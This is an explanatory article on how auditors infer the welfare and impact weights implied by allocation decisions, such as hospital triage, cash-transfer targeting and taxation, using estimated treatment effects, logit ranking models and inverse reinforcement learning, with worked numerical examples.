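# Auditing the Priorities Implied by an AI System's Allocation Decisions

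## What does it mean for an allocation system to have implicit priorities?

A value audit uses the past decisions of an organisation or a piece of software to work out whose welfare and which outcomes they favour. It applies wherever somebody has to share out something scarce, such as hospital beds, cash transfers, university places or a reviewer's time. Economists developed the method for public policy. It also works for automated systems because it mainly requires the decisions and an estimate of their effects, which an auditor can often get without knowing the reasoning behind the decisions.

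Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it, Anna and Boris, and a triage nurse or a triage program gives the bed to Anna. Perhaps Anna gains more from it, because intensive care would improve her chances a good deal and Boris's hardly at all. Or perhaps both would gain about the same, but Anna's gain counts for more because, for example, she is younger or has small children. A record of who got the bed fits either explanation. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) separates the two explanations for government programmes, because people who agree completely about who benefits most may still disagree about how much each person's benefit should count. Evidence can settle who benefits, but not whose benefit matters more.

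### The terms, with small numbers

The procedure that picked Anna is an allocation rule, meaning any procedure, human or automated, that decides which cases receive a scarce resource and in what order. An allocation rule may be a score, a waiting list, a yes-or-no test or the habits of a committee.

Suppose Anna has an 80% chance of survival with an intensive care bed and a 50% chance without it, while Boris has a 60% chance with it and a 50% chance without it. The per-case benefit, which economists also call the treatment effect, is the outcome with the resource minus the outcome without it. Here it is 30 percentage points for Anna and 10 for Boris. If Anna gets the bed, nobody can observe how she would have done on an ordinary ward or how Boris would have done in intensive care. These are counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened to each case under the other decision. An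 auditor has to estimate them, ideally from an experiment that assigned the resource at random.

A welfare weight is how much one unit of benefit to a given person counts in the objective that would justify the decisions. If a hospital bed would raise Anna's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and Boris's by 10, and both have a weight of 1, the bed goes to Anna without any favouritism. She would still get it if the hospital gave each of her points half the weight of Boris's, since half of 30 is 15. But if Anna would gain 10 points and Boris 30, giving her the bed would be the best decision only if a point for her counted at least three times as much as a point for Boris.

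The same arithmetic applies to groups. Björkegren and colleagues show that a rule that puts poor households first is compatible with a higher weight on the poor (if everybody benefits equally), equal weights (if the poor benefit more), or even a higher weight on the rich (if the poor benefit much more). A rule that looks neutral can also imply a strong preference. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of groups that receive equal priority although some benefit much less.

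One decision yields only a bound, like the "at least three times" above. Many decisions can narrow that bound to a single figure, and the informative ones are those where someone only just received or only just missed the resource. If a hospital admits parents whenever a bed adds at least 10 percentage points to their chance of survival, but admits everyone else only when it adds at least 20, then it gives each point twice as much weight for a parent as for anyone else.

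Resources also do different kinds of good, and an impact weight is how much one kind of outcome, such as health, counts relative to another, such as income. Suppose a clinic can give one course of physiotherapy, which would either send one patient home six days sooner or take two points off another patient's score on a ten-point pain scale. If the clinic counts the two patients equally and treats the one in pain, it is acting as if two points of pain relief were worth at least six days at home. But a higher welfare weight on the patient in pain could explain the same choice. Distinguishing these explanations requires many decisions and an assumption about which characteristics may affect the weights and which may affect only the benefits.

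Implied weights, finally, are the welfare and impact weights under which the observed decisions would be optimal, whether or not anyone intended them.

### Consistency and intention

Inferring weights from decisions is an example of what economists call revealed preference, where you infer what someone wants from what they choose. If a traveller takes a 3-dollar bus when a 15-dollar taxi would have arrived twenty minutes earlier, an economist would infer that the twenty minutes were worth less than 12 dollars to that traveller. The inference fails if the traveller did not know about the taxi or had only 5 dollars.

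Rothenberg's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an MIT working paper from the late 1960s, applied this reasoning to whole societies, whose evaluations of different situations show in the choices their institutions make. Somebody who watches an agent choose among outcomes with several dimensions can sometimes infer a consistent set of trade-offs between those dimensions, but Rothenberg called these trade-offs "observer artifacts". The agent can choose sensibly without ever having measured anything.

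A statement such as "the implied weight on parents is 2" therefore means only that the hospital's decisions are consistent with those of somebody who counted parents double and knew how much each patient would benefit. There are several ways this could happen without anyone at the hospital thinking that way.

The most likely reason that implied priorities differ from actual ones is a mistaken belief about benefits. If doctors thought the bed would add 30 points to Anna's chances and it really added 5, an audit that uses the true figure will find that they put a heavy weight on Anna, when they had only misjudged the benefit. Björkegren and colleagues name this as one reason why implied and actual preferences may differ. Another is that the decisions may depend on something the analyst left out. For example, if a policy is racially biased but the auditor does not let the weights depend on race,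 the audit may then show a preference for some level of income, because income is correlated with race. They compare this with an ordinary regression, which finds the best fit using only the variables it includes. Choosing the characteristics is therefore a substantive decision, and they advise including both those that people think should count and those that raise a suspicion of bias. Allocations also contain plain mistakes, which the method allows for with a random error term.

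There may also be no single person whose intentions explain the allocations. Rothenberg discusses a view, current at the time, that public policy is only the sum of many piecemeal bargains and that nobody ever evaluates the whole. Rothenberg rejected the extreme form of this view because it leaves cost-benefit analysis with nothing to analyse. Björkegren and colleagues say their method also works for allocations that result from deliberation among constituents, and this seems right as long as the weights only describe a pattern in the decisions.

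Software further widens the gap between consistency and intention. A developer might train a triage model to predict who will die within thirty days, because hospitals record deaths, and the hospital might then treat patients in order of predicted risk. The people involved see the training target as a technical choice and may never discuss it as a question of values. But a patient's risk of death is different from how much treatment would reduce that risk. Suppose treatment would lower one patient's risk from 60% to 55%, and another's from 20% to 5%. The model ranks the first patient higher, although the gain is 5 points rather than 15. That ranking is optimal only if a point of survival for the sicker patient counts at least three times as much. The hospital might well endorse that weighting, since many people think the worst off should come first, or it might equally be dismayed. Either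 way, the weighting came from the training target without anyone having to choose it.

An allocation system can have implicit priorities without using modern machine learning. In PROGRESA, the Mexican cash transfer programme that is the audit method's main application so far, the score that ranked households came largely from a statistical formula fitted to reproduce an income-based label of "poor" or "not poor". That label does not estimate how much a transfer would help. CDEP's *Auditing What Policies Value* (2023), a project summary from a development economics centre at Columbia University, calls this algorithmic targeting and presents the audit as a way to "close the loop between societal debate and algorithmic implementation".

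### Where the idea comes from

The method grew out of cost-benefit analysis, the practice of adding up what a public project gives people and what it takes from them. Simple addition counts a dollar to a rich district the same as a dollar to a poor one. Economists who disliked this needed weights, and one obvious source was governments' past decisions.

Dorfman made an early proposal of this kind in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. If a government will give up a dollar elsewhere to raise the income of an impoverished group by 75 cents, then income to that group has a "shadow price" of $1.33 (1 divided by 0.75). Governments make such choices all the time, so Dorfman thought that a study of administrative and legislative records of accepted and rejected projects should reveal at least bounds on these prices.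 Dorfman also saw that this would be hard, because officials usually see only two or three variants of a project, and these differ in many ways at once. One flood-control plan may protect more property than another and provide better recreation, but cost more, protect fewer lives and generate less electricity. If the legislature prefers that plan, an analyst can infer very little about any single trade-off.

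In 1968, Burton Weisbrod proposed that analysts of public projects in the United States weight each group's net benefits before adding them, and that the weights be inferred from the government's past decisions. For example, if an agency passes over a project that would bring 10 million dollars to a prosperous region and builds one that brings 8 million to a poor region, its choice makes sense only if a dollar in the poor region counts at least 1.25 times as much as a dollar in the prosperous one.

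McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, turned this into a statistical method and applied it to the California Division of Highways' choice of freeway routes. A companion paper of the same name, published the year before, covered the theory. The aim was to find an implicit criterion that the agency behaves "as if" it were following. McFadden tested what form of cost-benefit calculation fitted the agency's choices, how it implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether the routes were influenced by political factors, which an agency is unlikely to list among its criteria. A recent working paper, *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, examines a similar question for California's high-speed railway. It compares the proposed network with alternative designs and infers that the planners gave strong weight to winning political support.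 A design that ignored politics would have put the stations nearer to the dense metropolitan areas, where votes were harder to sway.

The other line of work comes from taxation. The standard theory of optimal taxation starts from a view of how much a dollar should count at each level of income, adds an estimate of how much less people work when taxes rise, and calculates the best tax rates. The "inverse optimum" approach runs this calculation backwards. In *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences*, Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012) start from observed incomes and marginal tax rates and recover the social welfare function that would make those rates optimal. As a rough example, suppose a government stops raising taxes on high earners at the point where they lose $1.50 for each extra dollar the treasury can give to low earners, because they respond to the tax by working less. That government is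 acting as if a dollar to a low earner counted one and a half times as much as a dollar to a high earner.

When Bourguignon and Spadaro applied the method to France, they found that under some plausible assumptions about how strongly people adjust their work, the implied weight on the richest taxpayers was negative. Taken literally, a negative weight means that making the rich worse off is good in itself. This can happen when tax rates are so high that cutting them would leave the rich better off and raise more revenue. The French rates probably came from politics and history, or from officials expecting a weaker response than the analysts assumed, rather than from a wish to harm the rich. In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US*, Bargain, Dolls and colleagues found that implied weights mostly pass this kind of consistency check, with an exception in how some countries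 treat the working poor. Strange weights are useful because they help auditors find where either the decisions or the estimates behind the audit need a second look.

Later papers refined the tax weights. Hendren (2020) derived them from the distortions caused by moving resources to each household, and Saez and Stantcheva (2016) generalised welfare weights so that tax theory could accommodate popular ideas of fairness. Björkegren and colleagues point out that all of this work concerns policies that depend on one characteristic, income before tax, and affect one outcome, consumption after tax. They allow many characteristics and several outcomes, but this requires more data. A dollar of after-tax income is already a measure of what a person received, whereas the benefit of a hospital bed differs from patient to patient and has to be estimated.

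### The objection from past mistakes

Weisbrod wanted analysts to judge new projects using the weights behind past ones. Critics considered this circular. They argued that if past decisions were sound, the government evidently knows how to choose and hardly needs the analyst. If past decisions were mistaken, because of poor information or because an influential politician wanted a dam in their home region, then using the weights would repeat the mistake in every later project and give it scientific authority. Dorfman had already raised a milder worry, that the weights might shift with the political and economic climate. Potts (1979), in *Politics, Social Cost‐Benefit Analysis and Planners*, criticized as questionable the assumptions about government behind the use of income distribution in project planning. Potts thought distributional weights were far inferior to direct economic policy and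 popular participation in planning.

The objection is correct that past decisions, however many, cannot show that the weights behind them were the right ones. Defenders of the audit accept this and no longer treat the weights as recommendations. An audit reports the weights under which a set of decisions would make sense, and the people responsible for the decisions, or those affected by them, judge whether the weights are acceptable. Mistakes in past decisions do not undermine the audit, since finding them is a large part of its purpose. Björkegren and colleagues describe the method as a tool for "course correction". A policymaker who was wrong about who benefits can see that the implied weights do not match their own priorities and change the policy. Rothenberg had similarly argued that an adviser's explicit measurements can be appropriate even when they do not match the decision-maker's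 past choices, if the decision-maker comes to agree that they are an improvement.

This reply holds only if the weights for new decisions come from a source other than past decisions, such as a public survey or an open debate about what should count. A hospital that inferred the weights from last year's admissions and built them into next year's triage model would be reasoning in a circle again. So would a hospital that trained the model to imitate last year's admissions, although nobody would have written the weights down.

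## How are weights calculated from decisions and estimated benefits?

The simplest version of the calculation needs a record of who received the resource, an estimate of how much each case would benefit, and the cost of treating one more case. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, derive it for yes-or-no decisions such as hiring and college admission. Treating a case adds its benefit, multiplied by its welfare weight, to the total that an optimal rule maximises, and it subtracts the cost. Treatment is worthwhile only if the weight times the benefit is at least as large as the cost. Dividing by the benefit turns this into a condition on the weight:

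- If the rule treats a case, the weight on that case is at least the cost divided by the benefit.
- If the rule does not treat a case, the weight on that case is at most the cost divided by the benefit.

For example, if a treatment costs 100 and gives somebody 4 units of benefit, treating them makes sense only if each unit is worth at least 25. (The division works only for people whom the treatment helps. No positive weight could justify a costly treatment that does harm.)

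The cost can be a lost benefit rather than money. When a hospital has a fixed number of beds, the cost of filling one is the good that the bed would have done for the next patient in line. An auditor will rarely know this figure, but it cancels out when the auditor compares two groups with the same cost.

Kasy and Abebe also cover rules that treat some cases at random. In those cases, the weight must exactly equal the cost divided by the benefit, because a decision-maker who preferred one option would always take it. But a clinic may draw lots because it thinks lots are fair, or because it is running a trial, and neither reason shows that it is indifferent between the patients.

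### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a clinic treats patients from two groups, A and B, and gives everyone in the same group the same weight. Benefits are measured in months of healthy life, and $c$ is the cost of one treatment. We can calculate the weights from just the marginal cases, the patients who barely received or barely missed the treatment.

| Group | Lowest benefit among the treated | Highest benefit among the untreated | Weight is at least | Weight is at most |
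|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | c / 2.0 = 0.500c | c / 1.8 = 0.556c |
| B | 4.0 | 3.6 | c / 4.0 = 0.250c | c / 3.6 = 0.278c |

In group A, the treated patient who benefited least gained 2.0 months, so A's weight is at least $c/2.0$, or $0.5c$. Treated patients who gained more give weaker lower bounds. For example, a gain of 5.0 months shows only that the weight is at least $0.2c$. The clinic also turned away a patient in A who would have gained 1.8 months, so A's weight is at most $c/1.8$, or about $0.556c$. The same method puts B's weight between $0.25c$ and $0.278c$.

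The ratio of the two weights is smallest when A's weight is as low as possible and B's as high as possible:

$$\frac{c/2.0}{c/3.6} = \frac{3.6}{2.0} = 1.8$$

It is largest when A's weight is as high as possible and B's as low as possible:

$$\frac{c/1.8}{c/4.0} = \frac{4.0}{1.8} \approx 2.22$$

So the clinic's decisions are optimal only if a month of healthy life in group A counts between 1.8 and 2.22 times as much as a month in group B. The range would be narrower if the marginal cases within each group had more similar benefits. For example, benefits of 2.00 and 1.98 in group A, and 4.00 and 3.96 in group B, would give a range of 1.98 to 2.02.

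Records of real allocations usually contain decisions that no set of weights can fit. Suppose the clinic also turned away a patient in group A who would have gained 3.0 months. That decision implies a weight for A of at most $0.333c$, while treating the patient who gained 2.0 months implies a weight of at least $0.5c$. No weight satisfies both, so an auditor who requires every inequality to hold exactly can't calculate one. The clinic may have made a mistake, the estimated benefit may be wrong, or the clinic may distinguish between patients within group A.

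### The welfare equation

Björkegren and colleagues get round this by allowing for errors. Their method can also handle several outcomes and many characteristics at once, and it uses a full priority ranking where one exists. They write the welfare gain from treating case $i$ as

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\left(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\right)$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is how much the treatment improves outcome $j$ for case $i$, and $b_j$ is the impact weight on that outcome. The term $a$ is the base value of treating a case, regardless of how the measured outcomes change. The welfare weight $w(x_i)$ multiplies the whole bracket and depends on $x_i$, the characteristics that the auditor allows to affect the weight.

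Suppose a school has a few tutoring places, and its priorities imply a value of 1 for each extra point on a test, 3 for each extra day of attendance and 5 for the place itself. Tutoring would give one pupil 4 points and 2 days, so its value before weighting is 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. If this pupil comes from a poor family and has a welfare weight of 1.2, the weighted value is 1.2 × 15 = 18. Another pupil, with a weight of 1, would gain 10 points and 1 day, which gives 10 + 3 + 5 = 18. The school should be indifferent between them.

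The base value affects how much favouritism the auditor infers. Suppose test scores are the only outcome, and the school chooses a pupil who would gain 1 point over a pupil who would gain 3. If the base value is zero, the chosen pupil's weight must be at least three times the other's. If the base value is 10, the totals are 11 and 13, so the weight need only be 1.18 times as high. Björkegren and colleagues note that differences in welfare weights explain most of the ranking when the base value is large, and that the benefits explain more of it when the base value is small. Kasy and Abebe's condition corresponds to the simplest form of this equation, with one outcome and no base value.

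The auditor must also choose the units for measuring benefits. Suppose a programme gives 20 pesos each to one household that lives on 100 pesos and another that lives on 200. The households benefit equally in pesos, so a rule that puts the poorer one first implies a higher weight on the poor. If the auditor instead uses the logarithm of consumption, which assumes that equal percentage gains are equally good, the poorer household gains 0.182 and the richer one 0.095, and the same rule is compatible with equal weights. Björkegren and colleagues note that if an analyst treats utility as linear when it is curved, the estimated weights can partly reflect that curvature. An implied weight on the poor is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the auditor measured benefits.

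### Stage one: estimating who benefits

The calculation has two stages. In the first, which doesn't use the ranking, the auditor uses data on treated and untreated cases, ideally from an experiment, to estimate how the effect of treatment varies with people's characteristics. The simplest method is a linear regression in which the effect of treatment is a constant plus an adjustment for each characteristic. If the estimated benefit of tutoring is 3 points for a pupil with average marks, plus half a point for every 10 marks below average, the predicted benefit for a pupil 40 marks below average is 5 points.

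A causal forest is more flexible. It grows many decision trees, each of which splits the cases into groups that respond differently to treatment, and averages their predictions. It could detect, for example, that tutoring helps pupils who are behind but only if they attend regularly, which a simple regression would not capture unless somebody had included that combination. But flexible methods tend to give noisier predictions, and errors in the predicted benefits carry over into the weights. Björkegren and colleagues used both methods on the Mexican data and got similar results.

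An analyst can predict benefits from many more characteristics than the weights depend on. The analyst can use any characteristic recorded before treatment, as long as they avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns in the sample for real differences).

### Stage two: finding the weights that fit the ranking

The auditor now has a predicted benefit for every case and a list that shows who had priority over whom. Each pair of cases gives an inequality. If case $i$ ranks above case $k$, then

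$$\Delta S_i + \varepsilon_i > \Delta S_k + \varepsilon_k$$

The random errors $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_k$ cover mistakes in the allocation and in measuring welfare. A ranking of 100 pupils contains 4,950 pairs, and the auditor looks for the weights that make the whole ranking most probable.

Suppose a hospital ranks a parent who would gain 1 unit above a childless patient who would gain 2. It also ranks a childless patient who would gain 3 above a parent who would gain 1. We set the weight on childless patients at 1 and leave out the base value. If the hospital made no errors, the weight on parents would have to lie between 2 and 3. If it can make errors, any weight is possible, but some weights make the two decisions more probable than others. Under the logit model, which Björkegren and colleagues use, the probability that case $i$ ranks above case $k$ is $e^{\Delta S_i}/(e^{\Delta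 S_i}+e^{\Delta S_k})$. The table shows the results.

| Weight on parents | Probability of ranking the parent first on day one | Probability of ranking the childless patient first on day two | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 88% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 37% |
| 2.5 | 62% | 62% | 39% |
| 3 | 73% | 50% | 37% |
| 4 | 88% | 27% | 24% |

The best estimate is 2.5. If the auditor had only the first day's decision, the estimate would rise without limit, because a higher weight on parents would always make that decision more probable. The auditor can calculate a finite weight only if the hospital refuses the parent in at least one decision.

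For a longer list, Björkegren and colleagues use an "exploded" logit, which treats the ranking as a series of choices. Somebody comes first out of everyone, then somebody comes first out of those who remain, and so on down the list. The probability of each choice is

$$\ell_i = \frac{e^{\Delta S_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{\Delta S_k}}$$

where the sum runs over case $i$ and everyone ranked below it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole ranking. If three patients have welfare gains of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 67% for the first choice times 73% for the second, or about 49%. The chance of exactly the reverse order is about 2%. A computer adjusts the welfare weights, impact weights and base value until the probability of the observed ranking is as high as possible.

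Often the auditor has no ranking and knows only who was treated. The same procedure works with a two-level ranking, treated above untreated, but the estimates are less precise because it can't compare two treated cases or two untreated ones. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, observing more rankings improved precision substantially once the sample used to estimate benefits was large enough. This is useful because rankings are usually much cheaper to collect than experimental results.

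### Normalisation and uncertainty

Doubling every welfare weight leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so only relative weights matter, and the auditor has to choose a scale. Björkegren and colleagues fix the size of the random errors and set the base value, which is the value of the treatment apart from its measured effects, at 1. An impact weight of 2 then means that one unit of that outcome is worth twice the base value. They calculate each welfare weight by multiplying factors for the person's characteristics. If the factor is 1.1 for each child and 1.3 for being unemployed, an unemployed parent of two has a weight of 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.3, or about 1.57, relative to an employed person without children.

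They also require every welfare weight to be positive, so that an outcome cannot be good for some households and bad for others. This makes the results easier to read, but it hides warnings such as the negative weight that Bourguignon and Spadaro found for the richest French taxpayers. The sign of the base value can still show some of this, because a negative value would mean the treatment is a burden that the policy places on the people it favours least.

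The estimated benefits are uncertain, so the weights calculated from them are too. An auditor who treated the benefits as exact would report confidence intervals that are too narrow. Björkegren and colleagues therefore apply a Bayesian bootstrap to the entire procedure. They give each household a random importance in the sample, then use the same importances to re-estimate the benefits and then the weights. They repeat this many times to see how much the estimates vary. An ordinary bootstrap draws households with replacement, so the same household can appear several times in one sample. This is a problem for causal forests, which fit on one part of the data and predict on another, because copies of one household could end up in both parts.

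### The exclusion restriction

When welfare weights and impact weights are estimated together, the auditor cannot tell their effects apart if the welfare weights can depend on every characteristic that affects the benefits. The auditor could reproduce the ranking by setting all the impact weights to zero and the base value to 1, then making $w(x_i)$ higher for whoever ranks higher. This would mean that the policy gives no weight to health, income or any other outcome. More data would not rule out this explanation, because it fits any ranking based on those characteristics.

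An auditor can estimate the weights by using an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some characteristics change how much a case benefits but not how much its benefit counts. Suppose a blood marker predicts whether a drug will work, and nobody thinks that people with the marker matter more than people without it. The auditor can then compare two patients of the same age and income, one of whom would gain 20 units because of the marker while the other would gain 10. If the hospital regularly puts the patient with the marker first, the most natural explanation is that it responds to the benefit. The auditor can use these choices to estimate how much the outcome counts, then compare patients of different ages who would benefit equally and attribute any remaining difference in priority to the welfare weights.

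Björkegren and colleagues argue that such characteristics are common because people's preferences tend to be coarser than the facts about who benefits. For example, a policymaker may care whether a family is large, but probably not how many of its members are women aged 20 to 34, even if that number helps to predict what the family does with a cash transfer. This seems plausible for many public programmes, but it is harder to defend for a machine-learning system with access to hundreds of characteristics. Such a system may prioritise people based on any of them, including those a person would consider irrelevant.

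The restriction can also fail when a characteristic signals something the auditor cannot measure. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who wants to help needy households and values the grant itself, regardless of how they spend it. If needy households spend more of the grant on food, and the auditor excludes the characteristics that predict food spending from the welfare weights, the calculation may wrongly show that the policymaker counts everyone equally and values food consumption. The auditor cannot distinguish these two explanations from the ranking alone. Björkegren and colleagues advise auditors to exclude only characteristics that are unlikely to signal a hidden reason for priority, and to report how the results change when they exclude different ones.

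An auditor who does not want to exclude anything can fix some of the weights and estimate the others. There are several ways to do this:

- Give everybody the same welfare weight, and estimate how much each outcome would have to count to justify the ranking.
- Assume that the policy values only one outcome, such as health, and estimate the welfare weights.
- Take the value of each outcome from outside, for example from medical research, and again estimate the welfare weights.

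The clinic example uses the second approach. It assumes that the clinic cared only about months of healthy life, so the ratio of between 1.8 and 2.22 could be calculated without an exclusion restriction. If the clinic also cared about pain, and the patients in group A were in more pain, the extra weight on A might disappear.

### Why benefits have to vary

Suppose everybody in groups A and B would gain exactly 2 months, and the clinic treats all of A and none of B. The weight on A is then at least $c/2$ and the weight on B is at most $c/2$. An auditor can conclude that A counts at least as much as B, but the ratio could be 1.01 or 100. In the earlier example, the auditor could calculate the ratio because the clinic accepted patients in group A who gained 2.0 months and refused patients in group B who would have gained 3.6. Here all the benefits are the same, so the auditor has no such difference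 to use.

The statistical method has the same problem. If every case has the same benefit, the bracket in the welfare equation is a constant, and the ranking gives information only about the product of that constant and the welfare weight. Björkegren and colleagues say that their method then reduces to a standard exploded logit that ignores treatment effects. That model describes who gets priority but can't separate the value of the person from the value of the outcome.

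Estimating impact weights also requires the mix of benefits to vary between patients. If every patient gains exactly 1,000 dollars in earnings for each year of life they gain, the auditor cannot tell from the data whether the hospital values longer life or higher earnings. The auditor could still estimate the welfare weights, because the total benefit varies between patients. To separate the two outcomes, the auditor needs some patients whose treatment mainly extends life and others whose treatment mainly helps them return to work.

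### Unequal costs and spillovers

The calculations above assume that every treatment costs the same. If costs differ, Kasy and Abebe's condition still works with each patient's own cost in place of $c$, so the auditor compares benefit per dollar. This comparison can mislead when no combination of the most cost-effective treatments uses the whole budget. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 dollars. One patient's treatment would use all of it and give 12 units of benefit, while each of several other patients would cost 4,000 dollars and gain 5 units. The cheaper patients benefit more per dollar, but the budget covers only two of them, for a total of 10 units. A clinic that weights everyone equally should therefore treat the expensive patient. An auditor who compared patients one at a time would wrongly conclude that the clinic favours that patient. Björkegren and colleagues point out that meeting a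 budget exactly becomes a combinatorial problem, in which the auditor must compare whole sets of cases.

Treating one person can also affect others. Suppose a hospital vaccinates a nurse instead of a retired person who sees few people. The nurse would gain 1 unit of protection and pass on 0.2 units to each of five patients, while the retired person would have gained 1.5 units. An auditor who counts only the benefit to the person vaccinated will find that the nurse's weight is at least 1.5 times the retired person's. Counting the patients brings the benefit of vaccinating the nurse to 2 units, which makes the decision optimal with equal weights.

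Spillovers matter mainly when they differ between cases. If every household that receives a cash transfer shares the same amount with its neighbours, the benefit of treating any household rises by the same amount, and the interpretation stays mostly the same. Measuring differences takes an unusual experiment. Björkegren and colleagues suggest treating different kinds of household in different villages and comparing the effects on ineligible neighbours. The experiment in Mexico allowed only an estimate of the average spillover.

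Some resources, such as tutoring hours, can be given in varying amounts. For these, the auditor estimates how much one more hour would help each pupil, given the hours they already get. If the school is allocating hours optimally by its own weights, another hour has the same weighted value for every pupil. So if another hour would add 2 points for one pupil and 1 point for another, the school is acting as if the second pupil's points counted twice as much. The auditor can calculate this ratio without looking for marginal cases.

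### Outcomes that people choose

A vaccine produces an immune response whether or not the patient values it, but a family that receives a cash transfer decides whether to buy more food, repair the roof or keep a child in school. Björkegren and colleagues show that the impact weights have a different meaning when outcomes depend on recipients' decisions.

Suppose a family has already divided its money in the way it thinks best, so it gets as much from the last peso spent on food as from the last peso spent on school. If the government values food and schooling exactly as the family does, it has no reason to care which of them the family buys with the transfer. In the welfare equation, the base value therefore includes the whole benefit of the extra money, and the impact weights on food and schooling are zero. This follows from the envelope theorem, a standard result in economics about how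 the best attainable outcome changes when a constraint loosens.

The impact weight on a chosen outcome therefore measures how differently the policy and the people affected value that outcome. If parents value another day of school at 10 pesos and the policy values it at 15, the impact weight reflects the difference of 5. An impact weight of zero on schooling means that the policy values schooling as much as the parents do, not that it is indifferent to schooling. Björkegren and colleagues use this to test whether a policy is paternalistic, meaning that it values people's choices differently from the people themselves. The weight is harder to interpret if one family's choices affect other families, since a government may then want more schooling for the neighbours' sake without thinking that the parents have misjudged their own interests.

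### Operators who select on outcome levels

A private company may not be trying to help the people it selects. An employer usually wants the candidates who will perform best, rather than those whose performance would improve most if they got the job. Suppose getting the job would raise one candidate's performance from 98 to 100 and another's from 40 to 80. If the employer hires the first candidate, an audit based on gains (2 versus 40) will imply that a unit of improvement counts at least 20 times as much for that candidate as for the other. If the audit is based on the level of performance instead, the choice is consistent with weighting the candidates equally, since 100 is more than 80.

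For such cases, Björkegren and colleagues replace the benefit with the person's predicted outcome if selected, and count only the people selected. An auditor who assumes that selection changes everyone's outcome by the same amount can use the observed level of the outcome, without estimating treatment effects.

Whether this substitution is right depends on what the auditor wants to know. Kasy and Abebe distinguish between "merit", the quantity the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, and the outcome that matters to the person affected, such as income. An auditor who wants to know what the employer is maximising needs to use productivity. But an auditor may also ask which welfare weights would make the employer's decisions best for the candidates. That calculation uses the effect of the job on each candidate's income, even though the employer never considered it. Kasy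 and Abebe treat the resulting weights as a measure of how much social power different people effectively have. A profit-maximising employer may score well on the merit calculation and still make decisions that would be best for the candidates only if the interests of those with good alternatives counted for far more than the interests of the others.

### Sequences of decisions

The methods described so far treat each allocation as a single event, but a doctor who treats a patient over several weeks makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the patient's condition at the next. Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of problem since about 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores what happens, and learns how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher observes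 the actions and tries to recover the reward function.

Early methods needed either a full description of how the environment responds to actions or the freedom to try actions out, which is rarely possible with patients. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, proposed a version that works from medical records and builds the reward out of estimated counterfactual outcomes. For a cancer patient, the reward for action $a$ after a history $h$ of earlier symptoms and treatments is

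$$R(h,a) = w_u\,E[U(a)\mid h] + w_z\,E[Z(a)\mid h]$$

Here $E[U(a)\mid h]$ is the expected size of the tumour at the next step if the doctor takes action $a$, and $E[Z(a)\mid h]$ is the expected severity of the side effects. Both weights are negative for a doctor who wants to reduce both. If the weight on the tumour is larger in magnitude than the weight on side effects, the doctor is treating aggressively. In the terms used for allocation, these are impact weights. They are the same for all patients, so the method can show how a doctor trades off tumour size against side effects, but not whether the doctor favours some patients over others.

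The calculation adapts a procedure that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. It starts with arbitrary weights and works out which treatment decisions would be best under them. A statistical model then predicts how patients would fare under those decisions, and the program compares the predictions with the real doctors' results. If the doctors' patients had smaller tumours but worse side effects, the next set of weights puts more emphasis on tumours. The program repeats this until the difference is small. The analyst must also choose a discount factor, which sets how much later outcomes count. With a factor of 0.99, an outcome ten steps ahead keeps about 90% of its value, while a factor of 0.5 leaves about 0.1%. If the factor is wrong, the analyst could conclude that a doctor was trying to avoid side effects when the doctor was actually giving more weight to later outcomes.

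The predictions assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and that similar patients sometimes received the treatment and sometimes did not, which is called overlap. Bica and colleagues also had to correct for the fact that doctors choose treatments in response to how the patient has been doing. If doctors give a drug to patients who are already deteriorating, a model without this correction might predict that the drug makes people worse.

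Since nobody knows the true weights of real doctors, Bica and colleagues first tested their method on simulated ones. They generated 10,000 patient histories from an artificial doctor with a weight of −0.3 on tumour size and −0.7 on side effects, then ran their method and variants of it ten times each. Their method recovered the weights best. A version with a standard prediction model also gave side effects more weight, but its estimates varied much more between runs. A version that used only the patient's current condition failed to recover the weights. In the same setting, the decisions learned by these three methods matched the artificial doctor's 82%, 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, since the simulated doctor maximised a weighted sum of those two outcomes.

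They then applied it to 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. The largest weight was on reducing temperature, followed by white blood cell count, which agrees with medical guidelines. The learned decisions matched the doctors' 83% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for the other methods. However, these weights may not show what the doctors valued. Doctors give antibiotics to feverish patients largely because fever can be a sign of sepsis, so a high weight on temperature may reflect its usefulness as a warning. Bica and colleagues say the model only identifies the factors that drive the decisions. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum and that the weights stay the same over time, and they leave relaxing both assumptions to future work.

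*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) treats inverse reinforcement learning from fixed records as equivalent to estimating a dynamic discrete choice model, which economists use to study people who make a series of decisions with the future in mind. It proposes a way to estimate the reward without first explicitly modelling how each action changes the situation. It also emphasises estimating the reward precisely, because a method can imitate past decisions well and still give unreliable predictions about what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, the 83% match in the antibiotics study is weak evidence about the weights, because different weights could lead to mostly the same decisions.

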